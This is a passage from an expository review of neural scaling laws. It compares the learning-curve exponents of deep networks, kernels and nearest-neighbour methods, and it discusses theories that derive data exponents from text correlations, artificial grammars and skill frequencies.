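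Other results use more realistic training, but they measure how many examples a learner needs to do better than guessing as the input dimension d grows and the form of the target stays fixed. In the simulations of *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025), three-layer networks begin to learn a hierarchical target once the number of examples exceeds about d^1.5, or about 32,000 examples when d is 1,000, and they outperform two-layer networks. The theorem requires layer-by-layer training with some artificial steps, but the simulations also work with ordinary gradient descent. Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar gap between two and three layers in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*. Their learner fits each layer by a spectral method instead of gradient descent, and the gap depends on a step that they conjecture but do not prove.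 Neither paper gives the exponent of a learning curve for data of fixed dimension.

Much deeper targets become learnable if the training data include the intermediate results. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) considers examples that each carry many labels. Some labels are simple functions of the input, such as "curved line" in a picture, and others are simple functions of simpler labels, such as "leaf". Daniely proves that gradient descent, training a residual network one layer at a time, learns all the labels from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, the number of labels and one over the error. The algorithm works without information about which labels depend on which.

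The extra labels are essential because a target of this kind could compute a cryptographic function, which is probably impossible to learn efficiently from its inputs and final outputs alone. Daniely argues that people provide the intermediate labels in practice, because the internet contains descriptions of things at every level of complexity. But the theorem requires every training example to have all of its labels, and a photograph of a dog is usually labelled "dog" but not also "animal", "fur" and "ear". Daniely leaves partially labelled examples to future work.

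### Do networks learn programs?

A more ambitious reply to the claim that power laws reveal little about networks is that networks learn programs, which lets them escape the limit set by dimension. A program reaches a complicated result through many small steps, each using only a few earlier results. Composed functions have the same form, with t as the number of inputs per step. The number of parameters needed for arbitrary smooth functions of many variables grows exponentially with the dimension, but any calculation that a moderate-sized Boolean circuit can perform also fits in a moderate-sized neural network. Since networks learn tasks with millions of inputs, the argument goes, those tasks must have efficient programs, and training must find something like them.

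Modular addition is the clearest example. For the prime 113 there are 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. A lookup table built from 30% of them is no better than chance on the other 8,900 or so. Small transformers at first also fit the training pairs and fail on the rest. With much longer training, their accuracy on unseen pairs rises to nearly 100%, and their weights then add the numbers as angles on a circle, as in the exact solution described earlier. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced how a unit that responds to cars in an image classifier combines the outputs of units for wheels, windows and car bodies.

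These cases prove that networks can learn procedures that lookup tables and nearest-neighbour rules do not learn. Researchers do not know how typical the cases are, because they have fully decoded only a few networks, most of them small. The cryptographic example shows that representing a program is much easier than finding it. Defenders of the hypothesis concede that they cannot precisely define a program in continuous weights or explain how gradient descent searches for one.

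The hypothesis also predicts exponents that are too large. If a single short program solved a whole task, the bound for finite classes would guarantee that error falls at least as fast as 1/n, and language models improve far more slowly. But text may require a great many separate programs, some of them rarely useful. If their frequencies follow Zipf's law and a network needs only a few relevant examples to learn each one, then Hutter's formula applies with programs in place of items, and the frequencies in the data again determine the exponent. The network would have an advantage over a table because one program covers countless inputs that a table would have to store one by one.

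Schmidt-Hieber's rate leads to a similar ambiguity. With s = 1, a data exponent of 0.28 corresponds to t = 5. This exponent could describe either a network that has found five-input components in data of much higher dimension or a nearest-neighbour learner on five-dimensional data.

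## Experiments comparing neural networks with other learners

The separation theorems prove that networks can learn some targets faster than fixed kernels can, but they do not show whether tasks involving photographs or text are among those targets. To find out, researchers train several learners on the same growing data. If the learning curve is written as E + A·n^(−α), they can test three claims: that only neural networks follow a power law, that networks have a larger exponent α, and that networks have a smaller constant A. Researchers cannot estimate α from a comparison at a single sample size.

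### Power laws without neural networks

Like neural networks, Gaussian and Laplace kernels follow power laws on real images, even though they measure the similarity of two images only by their pixel-by-pixel distance. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, trained both kernels to tell odd from even digits in MNIST and to separate two groups of five classes in CIFAR-10. With either kernel, the exponent was about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, both for squared error and for the share of wrong labels. Varying the Laplace kernel's distance scale from 10 to 10,000 on MNIST did not change the exponent, although the shortest scale raised the error by a constant factor.

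Spigler and colleagues also predicted these exponents without using the learning curves. As in the earlier calculation of a kernel's loss, they took the error to be the variance of the labels beyond the kernel's first n components. This variance fell as n grew, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.07. These predictions support the calculation on real images, although the difference between the predicted 0.07 and the measured 0.1 greatly changes the amount of data needed.

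Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) report the longest kernel learning curves in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*. Comparing all pairs of pictures in CIFAR-10 takes about 300 hours on a graphics processor with a good convolutional kernel derived from a network, but less than a minute with a simple distance-based kernel. By spreading the work over many machines, the team trained on up to 5 million pictures from CIFAR-5m, a collection produced by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The squared error fell slowly between 10 and 100 pictures, then followed a power law over four to five orders of magnitude of sample size, compared with the two to three that Hestness and colleagues covered with networks.

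Simple text classifiers also keep improving over a long range of sample sizes. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) trained four learners on up to a billion words of text to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". One was essentially a lookup table that counted how often each choice had occurred between the same two neighbouring words. None had levelled off at a billion words. Banko and Brill describe the curves as log-linear, meaning that accuracy rises in a straight line against log n. Such a line cannot continue for ever, because accuracy would pass 100%, but it is hard to distinguish from a power law with a small exponent. If error falls from 20% to 10% over three orders of magnitude, then at the midpoint on the log scale it is 15% on a log-linear curve and 14.1% on a power law.

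Results for standard classifiers on tabular data are more mixed. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) is a database of learning curves for 28 learners on 265 datasets, starting from 16 training examples. In about 14% of the curves, the error rose significantly at some point or the returns from extra data did not diminish steadily. The proportion was 1.5% for decision trees, 3.8% for nearest neighbours and 27.9% for a simple fully connected network. A four-parameter power law fitted the steadily falling curves with less than a tenth of the squared error it had on the others. On these data, nearest neighbours therefore follow the expected shape more reliably than networks do. But four parameters can fit many smooth curves, and Viering and Loog found both exponential and power-law curves in their review, with no universal model.

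### Nearest neighbours on artificial clusters

Artificial data let researchers compare a measured exponent with a known structure. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Ari Brill (2024), who is not the Brill of the text experiments, builds datasets using percolation theory, in which each site of a large grid is occupied at random with some probability and neighbouring occupied sites join into clusters. Below a critical probability, there are many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. These clusters act as subtasks, most of them rare, as in Hutter's lookup-table model. Above the critical probability, one cluster dominates, and the exponent depends on its dimension. The same construction can therefore produce the data structures assumed by both of the main explanations for power laws.

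At the critical probability, a cluster branches like a tree and, on a grid with enough dimensions, has a fractal dimension of 4. In a later test, nearest-neighbour regression on one such cluster had an exponent of 0.49, close to the 0.5 given by the formula 2/d. Placing the cluster in a space with more coordinates made no difference. Neural networks fitted the theory less well, with exponents of about 0.7 and 0.5 even after extensive tuning, where the formula 4/d gives 1. They matched the prediction only for strongly nonlinear targets and over short ranges. The nearest-neighbour test used a simpler, linear target, so the results can't be used to rank the two learners. They do suggest that the dimension argument is easier to confirm for nearest-neighbour regression, the method on which its geometry is based.

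Power-law learning curves also appear outside machine learning. According to Novikov, researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work had independently arrived at the formula a/(1 + a) for learning from rare cases.

### A network and its own kernel

The most direct test of whether networks have larger exponents is by Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. The task was to tell dogs from horses in pictures from CIFAR-5m. They compared three learners:

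- a convolutional network of ordinary width, with 64 channels in its first layer
- its finite-width kernel, which measures the similarity of two pictures by how similarly small changes to the network's starting weights affect its output for each
- its infinite-width kernel, the NTK

All three learners become the same at infinite width, so a difference between them at ordinary width reflects the change in the network's features during training. To preserve this equivalence, Vyas and colleagues trained all three by the same method, with the same batch size and learning rate, and stopped each when its test error was lowest. Results were worse when they solved the kernel equations directly with the best penalty on large weights, so the shared method did not put the kernels at a disadvantage.

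They fitted the share of wrong labels with

error = A·(1/n + c)^α

where c allows the curve to flatten. The exponent was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the finite-width kernel. Well above the floor, halving the error would take about 10, 26 and 42 times as much data respectively. The next table shows how the exponents of the network and the infinite-width kernel responded to changes in the set-up.

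| Set-up | Network | Infinite-width kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.307 | 0.213 |
| Width 16 | 0.276 | 0.213 |
| Width 1,024 | 0.279 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 | 0.213 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 | 0.213 |
| Whole training set in each update | 0.294 | 0.213 |
| No momentum | 0.310 | 0.213 |
| No early stopping, width 512 | 0.292 | 0.219 |
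| Odd or even house numbers, different network | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The network has the larger exponent in every row but one. Its advantage disappears when the learning rate is extremely low. Vyas and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat that test at other widths, so they left open whether the advantage depends on ordinary learning rates. On a small artificial task, the network still beat both kernels at the lowest learning rates, though only at one sample size.

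With 4,000 pictures, the network's error first fell as the width increased, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer in the house-number task, where using 1,000 training pictures made it practical to test widths up to 4,096. This would be expected if the network's advantage over the kernel comes from feature learning, which fades as the network gets wider.

The network's features also kept improving with more data. Vyas and colleagues extracted a kernel from the network at the end of training instead of the start. When they trained the network on n pictures and fitted the extracted kernel to the same pictures, the kernel's error was close to the network's. But when they extracted a kernel after training on 16,000 or 64,000 pictures and fitted that fixed kernel to samples of different sizes, its exponent was only about 0.10, probably because a kernel with good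 features has less to gain from further examples. The network's exponent therefore depends on learning better features as n grows. Explanations based on the dimension of the data usually assume a fixed representation, so they leave out this improvement.

### How much the range of sample sizes matters

Vyas and colleagues measured their curves from 500 to 64,000 pictures, and the network's error fell from 15.0% to 4.1% over that range. The average slope was 0.30 between 500 and 4,000 pictures but 0.23 between 8,000 and 64,000. The fitted exponent of 0.307 comes from a model in which the curve flattens because the error is approaching a floor. If there is no floor, the exponent at large n is closer to 0.23, and the network's lead over the kernel might be much smaller, depending on how much the kernel's curve also flattens.

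The network's slope, measured over a single doubling of the data, varied between 0.14 and 0.35. An estimate of the network's exponent from only two or three sample sizes could therefore have fallen above or below the kernel's.

Which learner seems better also depends on the range of sample sizes. Suppose the network's error falls with an exponent of 0.307 and the kernel's with 0.213, neither curve has a floor, and they cross at 1,000 examples. The kernel's error is then about a fifth lower than the network's at 100 examples, 24% higher at 10,000 and 91% higher at a million. The results for dogs and horses were similar, in that the network had no clear lead on small training sets. In the house-number task, the network led throughout.

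### Kernels with different exponents

Vyas and colleagues compared the network only with its own kernels, and they caution that some other kernel might do better. Adlam and colleagues found that the choice of kernel affects the exponent. They tested the infinite-width kernels of a fully connected network, a convolutional network, and a convolutional network with pooling, which averages the features of neighbouring positions. The exponent was smallest for the fully connected kernel and largest for the convolutional kernel with pooling. Because these kernels involve no feature learning, part of a convolutional network's advantage over a simple kernel may come from its architecture alone.

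This seems to contradict the finding that Gaussian and Laplace kernels have the same exponent. Spigler and colleagues offer a formula that helps to reconcile the two results. Suppose that the target is a random function whose wave components weaken as frequency^(−T), and that those of the kernel weaken as frequency^(−S). In d dimensions, the exponent for squared error is the smaller of

(T − d)/d and 2S/d

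The kernel affects the exponent only when the second term is smaller than the first, in which case an unsuitable kernel limits it. For example, a Laplace kernel has S = d + 1, so its exponent cannot exceed 2 + 2/d, even on an extremely smooth target that a Gaussian kernel learns exponentially fast. The formula covers only kernels that depend on distance alone, which all have the same waves as components. A convolutional kernel compares pictures patch by patch, so it has different components and may need fewer of them to describe the same labels.

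The exponent also depended on the test images. All the kernels were trained on CIFAR-5m, and the exponent was largest on new images from CIFAR-5m, smaller on CIFAR-10, and smaller still on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set that resembles the training data less. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, higher-resolution images gave a larger exponent. Published exponents for a network and a kernel may therefore differ because of the resolution or the test set, even if they are reported for the same data source.

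Adlam and colleagues did not plot networks' learning curves next to those of the kernels. The evidence supports the claim that a network can have a larger exponent than its own kernel, but not the claim that networks have larger exponents than every kernel. Testing the broader claim fairly would require tuning the kernel for the task as carefully as engineers tune networks.

### When feature learning makes the curve steeper

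Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, give a condition that determines whether feature learning changes the exponent or only the constant. Their model is a two-layer linear network built on the components of an initial kernel. Training can change how the network weights these components but cannot add new ones. Each training step uses fresh data, and the exponent describes how the loss falls with the number of steps, t.

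Suppose the kernel's eigenvalues fall as i^(−b) and the variance of the target beyond its first i components falls as i^(−bβ). With a fixed kernel, t steps are enough to learn the components with eigenvalues above about 1/t, which are the first t^(1/b) components. The loss is the variance of the remaining components, which falls as t^(−β).

The task counts as hard if β is below 1. A fixed kernel would then need infinitely large weights to represent the target exactly. As the network approaches the target its weights keep growing, which strengthens the kernel and speeds up training. If the loss falls as t^(−χ), the kernel grows as t^(1−χ), so t steps have the effect of t^(2−χ) steps with the original kernel. Substituting this into the fixed-kernel formula gives

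t^(−χ) = t^(−β(2−χ)), that is, χ = 2β/(1 + β)

If β is 0.2, χ is one third, so halving the loss takes 8 times as many steps instead of 32. For a very hard task, the exponent nearly doubles. If β is above 1, the weights stay finite and feature learning only lowers the constant. Feature learning doesn't change the exponent for the number of parameters in either case.

Bordelon and colleagues report that real datasets usually count as hard. They tested the formula on nonlinear networks learning functions on a circle, where they could choose β, and the predicted exponents were very accurate for β both above and below 1. The formula also worked for a million artificial handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5m, the network followed the predicted curve at first but later improved faster, so reweighting existing components does not account for all of the gain on photographs. In an earlier experiment in *A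 Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), networks that learned features also had substantially different exponents for loss against computing power from linearised ones. The kernels of the feature-learning networks kept changing throughout training.

In the dog-and-horse task, the infinite-width kernel's exponent is 0.213. From this the formula gives 0.35, somewhat above the network's 0.307. The agreement is suggestive at best, because one exponent describes how squared error changes with training steps and the other how classification error changes with sample size.

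### Comparing architectures

There is less evidence comparing different types of network. Hestness and colleagues found nearly equal exponents for two architectures trained on the same text. Their LSTMs cannot be compared directly with the transformer of Kaplan and colleagues because the two studies used different texts and tokens. The particle-collision experiments used the same data for the transformer and the simpler networks, and neither type had the larger exponent on every process.

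The theory of Bordelon and colleagues predicts that an architecture whose initial kernel has a larger β should also have a larger exponent once it learns features. Researchers could then rank architectures by their kernels before training any networks. Bordelon and colleagues say the prediction still needs much more testing. It would be consistent with the kernel results on images, where convolution and pooling raised the exponent.

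Networks can have the same scaling exponent but improve in different ways. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on increasingly large samples from three image collections and, separately, increasingly wide networks on small samples. The exponent was about 0.5 in both cases. They also measured the effective rank of the neural tangent kernel, roughly the number of independent directions in which training changes a network's predictions. This rank fell as the data grew and rose as the width grew. They argue that a small network with a lot of data has to concentrate on the most useful directions, whereas a wider one can use more of them.

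These experiments were in the variance-limited regime, where Bahri and colleagues had measured an exponent close to 1. Nikolaou and colleagues could not reproduce that value and suspect that differences in learning rates and starting weights are responsible. They also found that feature learning had already faded at widths less than a tenth of those typical of large language models. Other ways of scaling the starting weights and learning rates preserve feature learning at any width, so this limit need not apply to language models. But if a comparison uses the standard scaling and widens the network as the data grow, the network may gradually turn into the kernel it is being compared with.

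### Which learner has the lower error

The claim about constants is hard to test when exponents differ, because A is the excess error extrapolated back to a single example. Researchers instead compare errors at a particular sample size. Adlam and colleagues collected the following accuracies on CIFAR-10. The kernels learned from 20 altered copies of each training picture, and the networks also learned from altered pictures.

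| Design | Kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional with pooling | 91.2% | 96.0% |

Networks are ahead by about four to five percentage points in each row, but their lead depends partly on tuning. With a low learning rate and no penalty on large weights, the fully connected network reached only 65.3%. With those settings, a convolutional network of another design reached 84.4%, slightly below the 84.8% of a matching kernel, but it reached 86.7% with a better learning rate and penalty.

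Networks do not always outperform kernels. On Tiny ImageNet, without altered copies of the training pictures, the best kernel classified 44.7% of pictures correctly, compared with 43.1% and 45.4% for two modern networks. In predicting the biological activity of small molecules, a kernel derived from a simple graph network had an average precision of 0.27, compared with 0.20 and 0.23 for ordinary graph networks and 0.30 for the best specialised system. With 1.6 million pictures from CIFAR-5m, a convolutional kernel reached 89.5% accuracy on new pictures from that collection, about the same as the 89.4% reported for a ResNet-18 network. This result does not contradict the larger exponent that Vyas and colleagues measured for networks, because the architectures differ, but it shows that a kernel can roughly match a network's accuracy with far more than 64,000 examples.

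Experiments can easily understate a kernel method's performance by accident, because exact kernel calculations on millions of examples take so much computation that researchers often use approximations. Adlam and colleagues tested four approximations on 1.6 million pictures, and all had considerably higher errors than a nearly exact solution. Someone who used such an approximation only on the larger training sets would flatten the kernel's learning curve and underestimate its exponent.

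Another difficulty in the text experiment is that an apparent difference in exponents may be a difference in error floors. Banko and Brill's companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reports that the learner resembling a lookup table is among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. That learner used only the words immediately before and after the gap, while the others in the main experiment also used a wider window of words and parts of speech. More text could not make up for the information missing from its inputs. Even for winnow, one of the learners with the wider window, Banko and Brill judged that 42% of the remaining errors came from ambiguous contexts that additional data would not resolve. They used every learner with its standard settings, so tuning could also have changed the order.

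Yan and colleagues likewise kept the default settings for all 28 learners, because tuning each one at every sample size would have taken too much computation. Their fully connected network improved markedly when they rescaled every input to the same mean and spread, which removed most of its irregular curves. Some of the remaining peaks came from an interaction between batch size and training set size. An exponent fitted across such a peak would reflect the training settings more than the learner.

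## Predicting exponents from the statistics of text

Havrilla and Liao's predictions for text start from an estimate of its dimension, which is hard to measure. Cagnetta and colleagues predict the data exponent without using dimension, from two properties of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, and how much a longer context (the preceding text) helps to predict the next token.

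### From correlations to an exponent

Two tokens are correlated at distance t if they occur t positions apart more or less often than their separate frequencies imply. Suppose a pair would occur by chance at 100 positions per million but actually occurs at 110. In a million positions, the expected surplus is 10, but random fluctuations are also about 10, so the correlation is indistinguishable from noise. In 100 million positions, the expected surplus is 1,000 and the fluctuations are about 100. The noise in an estimated frequency falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of positions, so detecting a correlation half as strong takes four times as much text.

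For each distance t, Cagnetta and colleagues collect the correlations of all pairs of tokens in a matrix and take its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in it. This strength falls roughly as t^(−β). Leaving out constants, n tokens of text reveal the pattern as long as it exceeds the noise, so the greatest visible distance t* satisfies

(t*)^(−β) = n^(−1/2), that is, t* = n^(1/(2β))

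The theory assumes that a network trained on n tokens cannot benefit from anything further back than t*, its prediction horizon.

The other ingredient is the entropy of the next token given the t tokens before it. It falls towards the irreducible loss as t grows, and the excess is roughly proportional to t^(−γ), an assumption related to one that Hilberg made in 1990. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers a possible reason for such a slow decline: a longer context gives more information about which grammar the text follows. If the network makes good use of everything within its horizon, its excess loss is the excess entropy at t*:

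excess loss ∝ (t*)^(−γ) = n^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325. Doubling the horizon takes 3.4 times as much text and lowers the excess loss by 20%. Halving the excess loss takes a horizon 8.4 times as long and about 42 times as much text.

Here, the classical rate of 1/√n limits how faint a correlation n tokens can reveal, whereas in the agnostic bound it limits the error of the whole model. The text determines how much the loss improves as fainter correlations become detectable. The predicted exponent is the classical 1/2 multiplied by γ/β, where γ/β is about 0.37 for TinyStories and 0.28 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

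### Tests on stories and Wikipedia articles

Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers with about 98 million parameters on samples of TinyStories and transformers with up to 600 million on samples of WikiText. To make the amount of text the main limit on performance, they trained for many passes over each sample, tuned the training settings for each sample size and checked whether larger networks did better. The table compares their predictions with 95% confidence intervals for the measured exponents.

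| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, 5 smallest samples | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured, 8 smallest samples | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured, 12 smallest samples | 0.149–0.175 | – |

The agreement is good, but the WikiText prediction is loose. Its error range runs from 0.116 to 0.166, so halving the excess loss could take from 65 to about 390 times as much text. On TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as larger samples are added to the fit, and with all twelve samples included, its interval barely reaches the predicted range. Some flattening is expected once the horizon approaches the longest context the network can read.

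The theory also predicts a separate learning curve for each context length t. Multiplying the loss by t^γ and dividing the sample size by t^(2β) should make these curves coincide. They do so quite closely on both datasets, and the match visibly worsens when β moves outside its error range. The exception is a LLaMA-style transformer on TinyStories, whose curves line up best at a β of about 0.65. That value would make the predicted exponent 0.25, but an exponent of 0.185 still fits the network's overall learning curve. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

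The researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained networks, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length and counting cannot give the entropy directly. A network's loss at each context length is an upper limit on the entropy. They kept only the short contexts where more training data no longer changed the result, which left three points for the central estimate of γ on WikiText. This does not make the argument circular, because γ describes how one well-trained network's loss changes with context length, while the exponent describes how the loss changes with n. Very different models also gave similar curves, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, and infini-gram, which only counts matching passages. An earlier estimate of γ from text compression, using different data, was 0.23.

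Neither the fit for γ nor the fit for the measured exponent subtracts an error floor. The two exponents can still be compared with each other, because if the loss equals the entropy at the horizon, a floor flattens both curves by the same factor. However, the values 0.185 and 0.141 are comparable with the raw-loss slopes of about 0.1 found in most of the earlier experiments, not with the 0.28 and 0.37 that Hoffmann et al. and Besiroglu et al. obtained after fitting a floor.

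The tests are also small. Even with the largest samples, the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, whereas current language models train on trillions of tokens and read contexts of more than 100,000. In WikiText, the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, and the fit for β excludes that range. The theory therefore implies that the exponent should change once the horizon extends into that range.

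An earlier character-level experiment supports the idea of a horizon. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained small transformers on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, limiting how many characters each network could read. The correlations fell with a β of about 1.4, so the sample size at which a context of t characters becomes too short should grow as t^2.8. The learning curves levelled off at sample sizes that fit this prediction. The exponent of the curves still had to be measured, because the theory did not yet include γ.

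### Which learners the formula should fit

The formula assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever lies within its horizon. Suppose that the loss from poor use of the visible context falls as n^(−δ). The overall exponent is then the smaller of

δ and γ/(2β)

If δ is larger, the statistics of the text determine the exponent. If δ is smaller, the learner's slowness determines it, because the learner can detect distant correlations long before it can make good use of nearby ones.

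Cagnetta and colleagues tested the assumption on contexts of up to 12 tokens in TinyStories, using only sample sizes far above the detection threshold. At every context length the loss approached its floor faster than n^(−0.185), as the theory requires. But they chose each floor to make the remaining curve as straight as possible, and the exponent is sensitive to that choice.

They expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods, shallow networks and n-gram models, which predict the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens before. A vocabulary of 8,192 tokens gives 67 million possible contexts of two tokens and 550 billion of three. A learner that treats each context as a separate case, or relies on a fixed measure of similarity between contexts, falls further behind as its horizon grows. If so, the formula, unlike the explanations based on dimension, describes deep networks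 but not nearest neighbours or lookup tables. Their evidence for this comes from artificial grammars rather than text.

### What artificial grammars show

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model. A randomly chosen rule first replaces a class label with a group of s symbols. Further rules replace each of these with s more symbols, and so on for L levels. Every symbol has m alternative rules, whose outputs act like synonyms, and no two symbols can produce the same group. The learner receives only the bottom row and must predict the class.

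Deep networks learned the task from about C·m^L examples, where C is the number of classes. Two-layer networks needed a sizeable share of all possible inputs. With 16 classes, 16 symbols at each level, s = 2 and m = 16, the numbers are:

| Levels | Examples for a deep network | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |

The experiments with two-layer networks covered only two levels, but deep networks also lost their advantage when the researchers trained them in the kernel regime, where features hardly change. This happened even when the architecture matched the grammar. Feature learning therefore accounts for the difference, at least on these data.

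A deep network can succeed with so few examples because synonyms have the same correlation with the class. Once there are enough examples to measure that correlation, the network can treat each group of synonyms as a single symbol, which makes the input s times shorter. It can then repeat the step one level up. Measurements inside the trained networks support this account, since the representations became insensitive to swapping synonyms at about the sample size where the test error fell.

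Geometry cannot explain this success. For some settings, the grammar generates every possible input, so the data do not lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and changing one symbol can change the class, so the target is not smooth. The 4/d formula therefore does not apply in these settings.

Cagnetta and Wyart extended the grammar to predicting the last token of a sequence. Each level up the tree weakens the correlation with that token by a factor of m, so detecting it takes m² times as many examples. Using the extra level multiplies the excess loss by f = m/v^(s−1), where v is the number of symbols. The learning curve therefore falls in steps, and the line through the steps has the exponent

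ln(1/f) / (2·ln m)

With v = 16, m = 4 and s = 2, each step takes 16 times as many examples and cuts the excess loss to a quarter, which gives an exponent of 1/2, equal to γ/(2β) for the grammar. With four levels, about 350,000 examples are enough to detect the most distant correlations. A learner that counts whole 16-token sequences would need about 17 billion examples to see each one once on average. Transformers followed the predicted steps reasonably well, but nobody has proved that gradient descent works this way.

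In the same grammar, the architecture can change the exponent. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, compared transformers with convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position. Because the grammar also uses the same rules at every position, a convolutional network can learn the synonyms next to the missing token, where correlations are strongest, and recognise them everywhere else. Each further level then takes m times as many examples instead of m², which doubles the exponent. In the example with v = 16 and m = 4, the exponent rises from 1/2 to 1, and the measured curves match both predictions.

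To find the cause, the researchers also trained networks with the same local connections as the convolutional ones but separate weights at each position. These kept up with the convolutional networks for two steps and then slowed to the transformer's pace, which suggests that the advantage comes from weight sharing. Changing the optimiser shifted the transformer's curve without altering its slope, so the optimiser was not responsible. But the comparison favours the convolutional network, because its layers matched the grammar's tree exactly, and natural language has no such fixed tree.

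This result suggests that correlations between pairs of tokens do not set a limit for every learner. A convolutional network can combine evidence from many positions, so it can use a distant symbol before that symbol's direct correlation with the missing token is detectable. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore leave open whether an undiscovered architecture could have a larger exponent on real text than their formula predicts.

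### Skills and clusters in order of frequency

The main rival explanation is based on how often a skill is useful rather than how far back the relevant context lies. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that prediction consists of many separate skills, or "quanta", and that networks learn the most frequently useful ones first. If the frequency with which a skill is useful falls as a power of its rank, Hutter's lookup-table formulas apply with skills in place of items.

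Predicting an exponent requires the frequencies of the skills, which are much harder to measure than correlations between tokens. The measured exponents are also uncertain. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refitted losses from Michaud's group for six Pythia models, and adding an error floor changed the size exponent by a factor of nearly two. Frequencies of single tokens are easier to measure. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) use them to derive a power law that closely matches experiments on two text collections, but the law concerns model width rather than the amount of data.

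Brill's percolation model explains where a power law of frequencies might come from. At the critical probability on a grid with at least six dimensions, the number of clusters of size z falls as z^(−5/2), which makes the share of the data in the k-th largest cluster proportional to 1/k². In Hutter's notation a is then 1, and the data exponent a/(1 + a) is 1/2. A learner also has to fit the function within each cluster, so the total loss has two parts:

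loss ≈ A·n^(−1/2) + B·n^(−c/4)

Here 4 is the dimension of a cluster, and c is 2 for piecewise constant learners and 4 for piecewise linear ones. For piecewise linear networks, the cluster frequencies therefore determine the exponent in the long run.

For piecewise constant learners, the two exponents coincide and the formula becomes (1 + ½·ln n)·n^(−1/2). Its slope on logarithmic axes is only 0.41 at 10,000 examples, so an exponent fitted there would be smaller than the true 1/2. Brill tested this formula with a form of nearest-neighbour regression on 50 simulated datasets, and the results matched it. But the learner was given each point's cluster and the true distances within it, so the test checks the mathematics and not whether text consists of such clusters. Brill suggests that language models could improve faster than they do now, because their measured data exponents are below 1/2.

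### Power laws from data that have none

All of these accounts trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov show that the loss can follow a power law without one in the data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 connections. At each step, the walk moves to a randomly chosen neighbour of the current node. Most nodes have a similar number of neighbours, so visit frequencies do not follow Zipf's law, and correlations fall exponentially with distance.

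The loss nevertheless followed a power law with a floor, which fit the data curves with about one twenty-fourth of the squared error of an exponential. The researchers then repeated the experiment with increasingly realistic text. The table gives average exponents.

| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text from a model of token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
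| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The size exponent falls as the text becomes more complex, but the data exponent stays near 0.5 for every kind of text. The token-statistics theory does not easily explain this. In text from a model of token pairs, only the previous token matters, so a longer horizon brings no benefit, yet the data exponent is about the same as for web text. These figures do not refute the theory, however, because the networks read at most 100 tokens and the fits subtract a high floor, which Cagnetta and colleagues do not do. An exponent of 0.55 for learning to use the previous token also agrees with their assumption that learning within the horizon is fast.

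The frequency account is no more accurate on this evidence. For web text, with a size exponent of 0.5, the relation a/(1 + a) gives a data exponent of 0.33, well below the measured value. For the model of token pairs, it gives 0.49, close to the measured 0.55.

On the random walks, a lookup table that counts how often each node follows each other node has a larger exponent than the transformer. The table's excess error is proportional to 1/n, an exponent of 1, whereas the transformer's exponent was 0.75. The table has an advantage because it is built to use the fact that only the current node matters. The transformers also made a single pass over the data in batches of fixed size, so their exponent may partly reflect the number of training steps.

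### Exponents fixed by the training process

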